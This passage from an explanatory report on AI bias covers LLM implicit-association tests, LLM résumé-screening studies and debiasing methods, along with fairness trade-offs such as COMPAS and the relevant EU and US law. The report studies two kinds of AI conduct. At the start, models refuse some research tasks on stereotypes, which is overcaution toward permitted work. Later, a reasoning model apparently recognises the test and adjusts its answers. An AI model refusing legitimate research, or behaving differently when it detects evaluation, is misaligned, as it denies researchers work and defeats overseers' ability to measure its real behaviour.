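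The abbreviation for the Implicit Association Test, IAT, appeared in about 16% of Claude's reasoning texts but almost never in DeepSeek-R1's. Claude refused 21% of the tasks, mostly when the rule matched the stereotype, while 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when the rule went against it. Nearly all refusals were in the tests on race. Safety training may have affected Claude and o3-mini in opposite ways, but Lee and Lai could not test this directly.

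### Does step-by-step reasoning reduce the bias?

Apsel and Jones gave the word-list test to newer models with and without reasoning. They used 15 stereotypes for which the earlier study had found consistent bias and ran each test 50 times. The table shows the average scores.

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini | 0.52 | 0.49 |
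| Llama | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The fall was about 69% for both GPT and Claude, and the small changes for the other two were not significant. The Claude result is stronger evidence because the researchers compared Claude Opus 4.1 with itself, using a setting that turns reasoning on or off. For GPT, they compared two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, which may differ in other ways. Llama has no such setting, so they prompted it to think step by step.

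In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 24 sets of medical stereotypes. They found bias in all ten models, with average scores of 0.61 for race and 0.56 for socioeconomic status. Step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce the scores. Stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical decisions.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Apsel and Jones found a reduction in only two of four model families, and none when they prompted the models to reason, so a study of other models could easily find no average effect. The medical setting might also matter, because race and income are sometimes relevant to a patient's risk and a model may have learned to use them, though neither study separates this explanation from the first.

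Where reasoning lowers the score, it does not seem to erase associations in general. Apsel and Jones repeated their test with "cause", "restore" and similar words, and reasoning made no significant difference in any family. They suggest that reasoning lets a model apply values from its later training, which cover race and gender but not the connotations of "cause". The score fell most for stereotypes about race and guilt, which are widely recognised as harmful, and barely changed for associations with "dark" and "light" skin.

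A less favourable explanation is that the model recognises the test. Given an obvious list of names and stereotyped words, a reasoning model has time to infer what the researchers are looking for, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes did. A recruiter's prompt about two ordinary candidates would not contain that clue. Apsel and Jones accept that the models may only be scoring lower on this task while remaining biased in other ways. Testing reasoning models on realistic decisions, with each person's group signalled indirectly, would help settle this.

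### Why résumé studies disagree

Hiring is the most common test of realistic decisions, but studies disagree on which groups the models favour. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) ranked more than 500 résumés by how closely their vectors matched a job description. The ranking favoured names associated with White people and with men. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* describes the discrimination as strongest against Black men.

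Studies that ask chatbots for a judgement usually find an advantage for women. In *Auditing large language models*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues changed application materials to imply different races and genders, and found that models rated women and non-White candidates slightly higher. A larger experiment with about 361,000 invented résumés, summarised by the researchers in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, also found that models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. David Rozado gave 22 models pairs of identical résumés, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. According to Newsweek's *AI hiring favors women over equally qualified men, study finds*, every model chose the woman more often.

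The results may disagree partly because the tasks differed. A model doesn't have to write an answer when its vectors are compared, so training on preferred answers may have little influence on the ranking. That training does shape the ratings and recommendations a chatbot gives. Gaebler and colleagues suspect that this training caused the advantage for women and non-White candidates in their study, but they did not test this.

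The answer format also affects how large a bias appears. Suppose a model would rate one candidate 8.1 and the other 8.0. If it rates them separately in whole numbers, both get an 8, but if it has to choose between them, it can pick the higher-rated one every time. Rozado's result is therefore good evidence that many models lean in the same direction, but weaker evidence of how far they lean.

### An average gap near zero

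The choice of occupations can also change the result, as *Automating inequality?* found in November 2026. For this PNAS study, researchers at Bocconi University had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, with each model writing 60 per occupation. The models then scored the résumés and suggested salaries. The six models included GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek 3.2 (Antipov, 2026, *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ*).

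In occupations where women hold fewer than 10% of the jobs, women's scores were about 2.7% lower than men's. Where women hold more than 80% of the jobs, their scores were higher by about the same amount. The gap averaged close to zero across all occupations, so an audit that pooled them would have shown almost no bias, as with the hiring games from pymetrics.

A gap of this size can matter when an employer interviews only the highest scorers. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average is 80 for men and 78 for women, and the employer interviews everyone above 90. About 16% of the men and 11.5% of the women get an interview, for an impact ratio of about 0.72. In the study's own simulation, women in the most male-dominated occupations were 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening.

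The bias came from both the writing and the scoring. The models described women as friendly and willing to help colleagues more often than men. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references, a classifier still identified a résumé's intended gender from the wording 81% of the time. The models also scored the same document differently when the researchers changed only the stated gender. Giving the models detailed information about education and experience reduced the differences in writing, but the bias in scoring remained.

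Elass (2024) registered a plan for *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* that included a third condition, in which the model is not given the applicant's gender. Researchers can use this baseline to distinguish a penalty for women from a bonus for men, which they cannot do by comparing only women and men.

When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models recommended 1.6% less pay for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations with especially large real pay gaps, the difference reached about $186. When the prompt gave a name instead of a gender, five of the six models still recommended less for women in those occupations, while GPT 5.4 recommended more.

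Instructions did not reliably correct the models' gender bias. Asking for gender neutrality changed little, and asking the models to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, according to Carlos Carrasco Farré, an AI researcher quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026). He argues that earlier studies disagreed because the gender gap runs in opposite directions in different occupations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the experiments were in English, used the US labour market as their reference and did not follow real hiring decisions.

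A study of Mexican résumés supports the finding about occupations. Moreno-Okuno, Zamilpa and their co-authors (2026) created more than 14,000 résumés in six occupational categories and changed only the name and stated gender. Truck driver résumés scored higher when the applicant was presented as a man, while résumés for nurses and primary school teachers scored higher when the applicant was presented as a woman.

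But occupations cannot explain all of the disagreement. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. Every model that had received later training favoured women, and the advantage grew with an occupation's wage. These models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. The profiles stated each candidate's group and exact qualifications, whereas the Bocconi team's models wrote the résumés themselves. Running both designs on the same models and occupations would show how much these differences affect the results, but nobody has yet done so.

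In past experiments with human employers, which Wang and colleagues use for comparison, Black applicants got 32% fewer positive responses, disabled applicants 41% fewer and women 4% more. The models reversed this racial gap and narrowed the disability gap, but increased the advantage for women.

### What later training changed

Wang and colleagues also compared ten models with versions of the same models trained only to predict text. They measured each gap as the logarithm of the ratio between two groups' selection rates. The changes they reported imply roughly the following gaps in selection rates.

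| Group | Before later training | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women, compared with men | +3% | +13% |
| Black candidates, compared with White | +2% | +10% |
| Disabled candidates, compared with others | −3% | −8% |

This is good evidence that later training affects a model's hiring decisions as well as how politely it talks about groups. It also contradicts the simple view that such training hides the biases of the original text without creating new ones.

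Before later training, the models' decisions barely responded to qualifications, which suggests that they were not really doing the task. The small gaps between groups at that stage therefore do not show that the models had weak associations. Later training multiplied the weight of each qualification by about 3.4 to 4.5. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew slightly more, about fivefold, while the penalty for disability grew less, 2.5-fold. Much of the apparent amplification could therefore come from the models learning to use the information in a profile at all.

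When a profile did not include work experience, the models marked down women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more than others. Employers who expect less of a group do something similar when they know little about an applicant. The researchers could not tell whether the models' expectations were accurate.

### How far the results lead back to training data

Most of these studies infer the role of the training data from a resemblance between the model's bias and patterns in the data. The Bocconi results follow the share of women in each occupation, but several sources could produce that pattern, including stories about male engineers, official employment statistics and examples from later training. The age gap that Guilbeault and colleagues found is more informative because it appears in online media but not in the census. A model that reproduces it is more likely to have learned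 it from the media than from accurate facts about workers, but this does not show which documents it learned from.

Wang and colleagues came closest to tracing a bias to its source. They examined Olmo-3, the only model family in their study with fully public training data, and had a language model classify 110,295 examples from the safety part of its later training. Disability appeared in 4.6% of them, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The gap was wider among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, with 34% fewer about disability than about gender and 40% fewer than about race.

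They then measured how later training had changed each group's effect on the hiring decision inside the network. In the final layer of the largest Olmo-3 model, the effect moved in favour of women (+0.27) and Black candidates (+0.44) but slightly against disabled candidates (−0.08).

The data match the models' behaviour, but the comparison covers only three groups, which also differ in many other ways. A shortage of supportive examples would explain a smaller advantage for disabled candidates more easily than it would explain a larger penalty. The data also had more examples about equal standing for race than for gender, yet across all the models the advantage was larger for women than for Black candidates. Text from the first stage of training, which may often mention disability near illness or inability to work, could be part of the cause.

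Editing a model's internal activations could help show where an association influences a decision, but not which documents created it. Tracing the association to its source requires changing the data and training again. Researchers could take Olmo-3 from before its later training and prepare several versions of the safety examples that differ only in how many support equal treatment of disabled people. They would train on each version several times, because results vary between runs, and then repeat the hiring test. If the penalty shrank steadily as the number of supportive examples grew, the shortage of such examples would be at least part of the cause.

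A similar experiment could test the first stage of a small model's training, for instance by swapping "he" and "she" in a random half of the sentences about nurses. Repeating that stage for a leading model would be far more expensive, and outsiders cannot do it for commercial models whose training data are secret.

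## Correcting the data, the training or the decisions

Developers can try to correct a biased model by changing the data it learns from, the way it trains, or the rule that turns its scores into decisions. Most of these methods take the label and the inputs as given, so they cannot substitute for a better label, a newly measured variable or a control for a missing cause, and some make the need for these harder to notice.

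### Reweighting the data

The simplest remedy is to give some training cases more weight than others. To make up for a group's small size, developers divide each case's loss by the number of cases in its group. This helps a simple model fit the small group, but it does not make estimates from so few people more precise.

Another scheme breaks the statistical link between group and label. Each case in group a with label y gets the weight

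w(a, y) = P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y)

In the earlier hospital example, the files record a need for 27% of group 1 and 18% of group 2, and the groups are the same size. Each patient with a recorded need gets a weight of 0.225/0.27 = 0.83 in group 1 and 0.225/0.18 = 1.25 in group 2. With weights calculated the same way for the other patients, the recorded rate becomes 22.5% in both groups. This removes the gap, but the rate is still below the true 30%. If the groups had really differed in need, the same weights would have hidden the difference.

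Amsterdam tried reweighting on a model that selected welfare applications for a fraud check. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw described the project in June 2025. The model learned from past investigations and added up a separate curve for each input, like the pneumonia model by Caruana and colleagues, so it was not a deep network. The first version wrongly flagged applicants with a migrant background more often than others. After the city reweighted the training data, this gap shrank in tests. But in a pilot on real applications, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned it. The new applicants may have differed from the old ones, or the numbers may have been too small for a stable result. Weighting by group and label also cannot correct for the fact that the labels came only from people the city had chosen to investigate.

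### Synthetic patients

If real examples of a group are scarce, developers can generate artificial ones. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on about 68,000 chest X-rays from the Boston hospital, along with the radiologists' conclusions and the patients' age, sex and race. They gave it each conclusion eight times, once for every combination of two sexes and four racial groups. This produced 565,154 usable images in which the findings had little connection with sex or race.

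They trained a network first on these images and then on about 66,000 real ones. Its AUC was 0.798 in Boston and 0.726 on the NIH X-rays, compared with 0.772 and 0.661 for a network that had started from everyday photographs. The underdiagnosis gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell by an average of 19.3% but remained large. In a Spanish collection, the underdiagnosis gap between groups defined by sex and age fell from 60 to 49 percentage points, but the gap in AUC widened slightly, from 0.295 to 0.315.

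Moroianu and colleagues did not test an equally large but unbalanced synthetic set, so some of the improvement may come from training on more chest X-rays rather than from balancing the groups. Their generator also made 97,903 synthetic X-rays of Asian patients from only 2,452 real ones, so it could not add much variation that the real ones lacked. The team discarded images if a classifier did not recognise the requested race, which probably favoured images in which race was easy to detect.

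Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, report a larger effect. As they raised the synthetic share of the training data from zero to 100%, the racial gap in AUC fell from 0.062 to 0.010 and the gap between the sexes fell from 0.030 to 0.003. A separate test of error rates still found gaps of 2 to 5 percentage points. Training on real images alone gave an AUC of 0.911 in the first experiment but around 0.8 in their main comparison, which makes the size of the effect hard to judge.

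In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024), an earlier study from Google DeepMind, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues found that synthetic X-rays reduced the sex gap in AUC by 44.6% on images from another institution. In their skin-disease test, repeating the rare group's real images narrowed the gap only slightly. Synthetic data can thus help when examples are scarce, but a generator prompted with biased medical reports will attach the same biased labels to its images.

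### Training for the worst-off group

Instead of the average loss, group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, lowers the loss of whichever group has the highest:

min over θ of max over g of E[ℓ(f_θ(X), Y) | A = g]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, ℓ for the loss on one case and g for a group. The training program gives each group a weight, then repeatedly raises the weights of groups with a high loss and adjusts the parameters to lower the weighted total loss.

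The simple model in the earlier example must make the same prediction for 950 applicants from group 1, 80% of whom would do the job well, and 50 from group 2, 40% of whom would. The table shows the expected squared loss for three training aims.

| Aim | Prediction | Loss in group 1 | Loss in group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest average over all applicants | 0.78 | 0.160 | 0.384 |
| Equal weight for each group | 0.60 | 0.200 | 0.280 |
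| Lowest loss for the worse-off group | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.24 in group 2, because its outcomes are harder to predict. Moving from the second row to the third lowers group 2's loss by 0.03 and raises the other group's by 0.05. Worst-group training keeps making such trades because its objective does not separate the loss caused by noisy outcomes from the loss caused by fitting a group poorly. A model that could tell the groups apart would predict 0.8 for one and 0.4 for the other, without raising either group's loss to lower the other's.

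Group DRO can also fail to change a large network. If the network fits every training case almost perfectly, all groups have a loss near zero and there is no worst-off group to help. Developers therefore combine group DRO with strong regularisation or stop training early.

A less demanding method keeps the trained network and refits only its last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. This works if the network has learned useful features but its last layer gives too much weight to a shortcut. It cannot add features the network never learned. In a test by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), networks recognised water birds partly by the water behind them. Refitting the last layer on balanced photographs raised accuracy in the worst group from about 75% to 93%. In the brain-scan test by Pfeuffer and colleagues, the same step recovered about two-thirds of the AUC lost to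 confounding with age. Developers need group information only for the small balanced set.

### Making the group hard to detect

Adversarial training tries to keep the group attribute out of the features altogether. A second network, called the adversary, learns to predict the group from the main network's features. The training program adjusts the main network to lower

L_label − λ × L_group

where L_label is its own loss, L_group is the adversary's loss, and λ sets how much the second term counts. The main network thus improves by predicting the label well and by making the adversary fail. Like erasure methods such as LEACE, which edit a finished network, it can remove real signs of disease along with traces of the group.

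In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2021) trained about 3,000 models on census records and on pictures of digits with red or blue backgrounds. The adversarial methods left some group information in the features and reduced bias mainly because their losses balanced the groups. Reducing the share of blue backgrounds in the training data from 50% to as little as 0.1% lowered every method's accuracy for that group and its scores on the fairness measures. The researchers reported each method's best result on each measure separately, so a developer who has to choose one version would probably get worse results.

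### Several biases at once

Most tests of these methods involve one known bias. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, compared seven methods on harder problems. In the easiest task, a network had to recognise blond hair, and blond men made up only 0.86% of the training photographs. In the second, it had to identify the digit in a picture when seven features, such as background colour and texture, each gave a misleading clue. In the third, it had to answer questions about photographs, and nobody had a full list of the biases. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over groups.

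| Method | Hair colour | Digits | Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 80.3 | 42.0 | 44.8 |
| More weight for rare groups | 87.4 | 30.1 | 30.0 |
| Group DRO | 88.5 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| Adversarial training | 79.2 | 40.6 | 28.6 |
| Learning from failure | 77.8 | 56.6 | 45.1 |

The methods in the second and third rows helped with one known bias and did considerable harm in the other tasks. In each run of the digit task, the researchers named one of the seven biases. These two methods reduced its influence but left the networks dependent on the other six. Naming all seven did not solve the problem either, because seven features with ten values each have ten million combinations, so almost every group is empty or tiny. On the photograph questions, Group DRO reached 46.9% when the researchers defined two broad groups, but 10.8% when they defined 115.

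Learning from failure does not use group labels. It trains a network that relies heavily on easy patterns, then trains a second one with more weight on the cases the first got wrong. It did best on the digits but worse than ordinary training on hair colour, so it isn't a safe default. Shrestha and colleagues also found that the results of several methods depended strongly on the data used to tune them, so a developer who does not know which biases will matter in use cannot tune these methods reliably.

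### From one hospital to another

A correction can also work where developers made it and fail elsewhere. For *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, some in the ordinary way and others with several of the methods above. With ordinary training, the rate of missed enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 or over. Group DRO and adversarial training closed this gap while keeping AUC about the same.

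The team then tested the networks on X-rays from other institutions, looking at 16 combinations of a finding and a group attribute. In five of these, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere, and in three more, the gaps in Boston and elsewhere were only weakly related. A separate network trained at Stanford misclassified sick patients there as healthy about equally often for both sexes. In Boston, a gap opened because that error became 3.9 percentage points more common for women but only 0.8 points more common for men.

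For developers with data from only one hospital, the results suggest choosing an accurate network whose features reveal the least about patients' demographics, rather than the one with the smallest gap at that hospital. Adversarial training did best on average over 42 comparisons at other sites, but the reported p-values, some below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, overstate the certainty of the ranking. They are far too small for 42 comparisons, probably because they were calculated as if 1,000 resamples of the same results were separate evidence.

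Two differences may help explain why these findings seem to conflict with the erasure studies, in which removing race barely changed the racial gap. Some of the strongest results here concern age, and erasure reduced the age gap in Askari and Golnari's study too. Adversarial training also changes every layer of the network, including the earlier layers that erasure leaves as they were.

### Editing a language model's activations

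Developers can edit a language model's activations, the numbers its layers compute, while it reads a prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied this to hiring decisions. They used simple artificial prompts to find the directions in a model's activations that differ with an applicant's race or sex. For each direction, they then set every applicant to the same neutral value. If h is the activation, v the direction (scaled to length 1) and m the midpoint between the two groups' averages, the edited activation is

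h′ = h − (h·v)v + mv

If the averages along v are 3 for one group and 1 for the other, every résumé gets the value 2.

Prompts telling the models not to discriminate worked in simplified tests but failed when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female applicants. Editing the models' activations reduced the differences to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1, with little loss of general ability. This is better evidence than a test on artificial prompts alone, because the directions used for the edits came from simple prompts but still worked on realistic ones.

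The method requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed commercial models do not have. It also does not change differences in the résumés themselves. Since biases can cancel out across occupations, as in the Bocconi study, an employer would need to test the edited model on each type of job.

*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes a variant that runs the model on two versions of a case that differ in the group attribute. It then shifts the model's activation along the difference between the activations from the two runs. Developers choose the size of the shift by testing several values, because a stronger correction can lower accuracy.

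Changing a model's output does not necessarily erase an attribute such as gender from its internal representations. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports that a simple shift made Llama-2-7B favour words of the opposite gender in 92.6% of cases. New probes then recovered the original gender 99.3% of the time, up from 78.1% before the shift. The shift probably left a trace of the original gender because its direction depended on that gender. The paper's own method lowered the recovery rate to 63.3%, but it also lowered the accuracy of a probe for the person's profession by 6.7 points.

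### Separate thresholds

An institution can also leave the model unchanged and give each group its own threshold. This can correct a constant shift in one group's scores, but it does not help the model distinguish between people within a group. The institution also needs to know each person's group when it makes the decision, and it needs reliable labels to set the thresholds.

The support-desk model described at the start rejects 20% of suitable applicants in group 1 and 37% in group 2. To lower group 2's rate to 20%, the company would have to invite 64 more suitable applicants from that group. But all 700 rejected applicants in group 2 have the same score, so the company would have to choose among them at random and invite about 320 to find 64 who are suitable. The share of group 2's unsuitable applicants who are invited would then rise from 10% to 51%, compared with 20% in group 1. With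 a finer score, the company could find the 64 with fewer mistaken invitations, but equalising one error rate can still create a gap between the groups on another measure.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

This conflict follows from arithmetic. Suppose a model flags people as likely to have some outcome. For each group, let p be the base rate (the share of the group that has the outcome), FNR the false negative rate, FPR the false positive rate, and PPV the positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who have the outcome). Equal PPVs across groups are a simple form of calibration.

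Among n people, the model correctly flags p(1 − FNR)n. These make up a share PPV of everyone it flags, so it wrongly flags p(1 − FNR)n × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − p)n people without the outcome gives an identity that Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose the positive predictive value is 60% and the false negative rate 40% in both groups, but the base rate is 50% in one group and 30% in the other. The false positive rate is then 1 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 40% in the first group and 0.429 × 0.667 × 0.6 = 17% in the second. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal, the model never flags anyone wrongly, or it never flags anyone correctly.

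Yang and colleagues reported a similar conflict in the X-ray networks. For the label "no finding", networks with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration. When patients were grouped by age, the correlation between the two gaps was −0.85.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores US defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Its exact formula is secret, but it resembles a logistic regression. In May 2016, journalists at ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. Among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black and 23% of White defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were rearrested, it had rated 28% of Black and 48% of White defendants as low risk.

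Northpointe, the developer, replied that the scores meant much the same for both groups. Among those rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black and 59% of White defendants were rearrested. Both sides had described the same data correctly. The recorded rearrest rates were 51% for Black and 39% for White defendants, and putting these into the identity gives false positive rates of about 44% and 23%. With rearrest rates that far apart, only near-perfect prediction could have satisfied both sides.

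In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) dispute some critics' conclusion that making criminal justice prediction tools fairer must reduce public safety. They argue that these tools are trained to predict rearrest, not crime. They cite evidence that Black and White Americans use marijuana at similar rates, but police arrest Black people for possession about twice as often. A correction that makes a model worse at predicting arrests might therefore make it no worse, or even better, at predicting crime.

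They also trained a logistic regression to reproduce the COMPAS ratings. Black defendants were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the regression's predictions. At least part of this increase could come from turning probabilities into yes-or-no answers, as with the photographs of cooks.

When they required equal rates of low-risk ratings, accuracy against those ratings fell by 31% for Black defendants and 4.5% for others. Judged against actual rearrests, the correction reduced the number of people wrongly rated high risk from 90 to 3 but raised the number wrongly rated low risk from 231 to 421. A model that rates almost nobody as high risk would produce this pattern and meet the fairness requirement without better distinguishing people who are rearrested from those who are not.

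The argument about the label is sound, so a loss of accuracy in predicting arrests is a poor measure of the harm to society. There may still be some harm, because equal ratings fully correct the label only if the groups commit the relevant crimes at equal rates. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite studies that support this assumption for violent crime, but they acknowledge that reliable data on who commits crimes do not exist.

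### Making the better-served group worse off

If the only requirement is that error rates match, a developer can meet it by harming the better-served group. The support-desk company could randomly withdraw about 105 of its 500 invitations in group 1. The model would then reject 37% of suitable applicants in both groups, but nobody in group 2 would benefit. This is known as levelling down, and in 2023 Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell objected that many fairness methods reach equality this way in practice. In the test on hair colour, Shrestha and colleagues found that gains for blond people came with losses for others.

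One reply is to choose a different target. The company could require the model to accept at least 80% of suitable applicants in every group, and it cannot meet that target by withdrawing invitations. Group DRO also partly avoids pointless harm, because making the better-served group worse off improves its objective only if the worst-off group gains. That gain can still be smaller than the better-served group's loss, as the table of training aims showed.

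Another reply is that accuracy and equality conflict less often than the objection assumes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite work by Emily Black and colleagues (2024), who argue that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models, some of which disadvantage a group less than others do. Developers should therefore search for such a model before accepting any loss of accuracy. This works only while there is room for improvement, because the limit that Chen and colleagues proved for groups with different noise still applies.

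In some cases, approvals can rise for both groups. An earlier mortgage study, summarised by Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, reduced the gap in approval rates between Black and other applicants from 17.4 to 1.5 percentage points. Approvals rose from 4,722 to 12,494 for Black applicants and from 148,611 to 157,679 for others. Overall accuracy fell by about 3 points, and false positives rose by 362%. But the labels were lenders' past decisions, so a false positive was someone the model approved but a lender had turned down. The data cannot show how many of these people would have repaid, or how many would have defaulted and been harmed by the loan.

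When a programme has a fixed number of places, as in the health-care programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, admitting one person means excluding another. Replacing a healthier White patient with a sicker Black patient makes the first patient worse off but directs care to someone with greater need, whereas withdrawing invitations at random benefits nobody.

### When nobody recorded the group

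Most of these methods require group labels, which many institutions do not have. Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) proposed training on the hardest cases instead, whoever they are. For a chosen threshold η, their method minimises

E[((ℓ − η)₊)²]

where (ℓ − η)₊ is the amount by which a case's loss exceeds η, or zero if it does not. With η = 0.4, a case with a loss of 0.2 has no influence, and one with a loss of 0.9 counts five times as much as one with a loss of 0.5. With a suitable η, this limits the average loss of any group above a chosen minimum size, even if nobody can identify its members. In the researchers' test of a program that suggests words as people type, it made the program more satisfactory for users of African American English.

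A case can also be hard because its label is wrong. In the hospital example, doctors recorded the need for care in only 60% of the group 2 patients who had it. Ordinary training therefore gives a score of 0.6 to patients in that group who certainly need care. The 40% whose need went unrecorded have the higher loss, so training on hard cases gives them more weight and pushes the score further below the correct value of 1.

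Another option, which doesn't require group labels, is to make group membership harder for the network to detect. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) randomly rotated, slanted, shrank and warped chest X-rays before training. Differences in error rates fell by 5% between racial groups, 14% between age groups and 22% between the sexes. The method takes little compute, but the small effect on race suggests that many racial cues survive the distortion, as they did when Gichoya and colleagues filtered their images.

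An institution that wants to measure a racial gap can also estimate each person's race. In the United States, a common method combines surname and address:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(place | race)

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White, and a neighbourhood contains 0.2% of all Black residents of the country and 0.05% of all White ones. The odds that a neighbourhood resident with this surname is Black are then 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

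Errors in these estimates can distort the measured gap in either direction. Suppose two neighbourhoods of equal size have only Black and White residents, and one is 80% Black and the other 20% Black. If a bank approves 50% of White and 30% of Black applicants in both, the true gap is 20 points. Approval rates are 34% in the first neighbourhood and 46% in the second, so an auditor who labels everyone by the local majority finds a gap of only 12 points. Weighting each person by the probability that they are Black or White, based on their neighbourhood, gives an even smaller gap of 7.2 points.

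Now suppose the bank ignores race but approves 30% of applicants in the first neighbourhood and 50% in the second. The true gap is 12 points. Weighting by probability gives that figure, but labelling people by the local majority gives 20 points. With only estimated races, the auditor cannot tell which case applies. Asking a random sample of applicants for their race would help, if enough of them answered.

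### What the law allows

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation forbids organisations to process data on race, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. This restriction does not cover sex or age. Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act creates an exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit. They may use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymous records, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the data and delete them after the correction. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems and delaying many of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Even when developers may use the data to correct bias, any separate thresholds they set for different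 groups must still comply with discrimination law.

US law more often restricts the correction itself. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Using separate thresholds for these groups in a hiring model would normally violate this rule if the model's score counts as an employment test. Federal rules also generally prevent lenders from asking applicants about race, with exceptions such as mortgages. This is one reason auditors estimate applicants' race.

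It is probably safer to use group data during development, for example to choose between models that apply one rule to everybody. The law professor Pauline Kim argued in 2022 that such steps do not automatically count as discrimination, but there is little case law on AI models. The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 and the planned withdrawal of the federal selection guidelines, both described earlier, reduce the pressure on employers to look for a less discriminatory model, but the ban on separate cut-offs remains.
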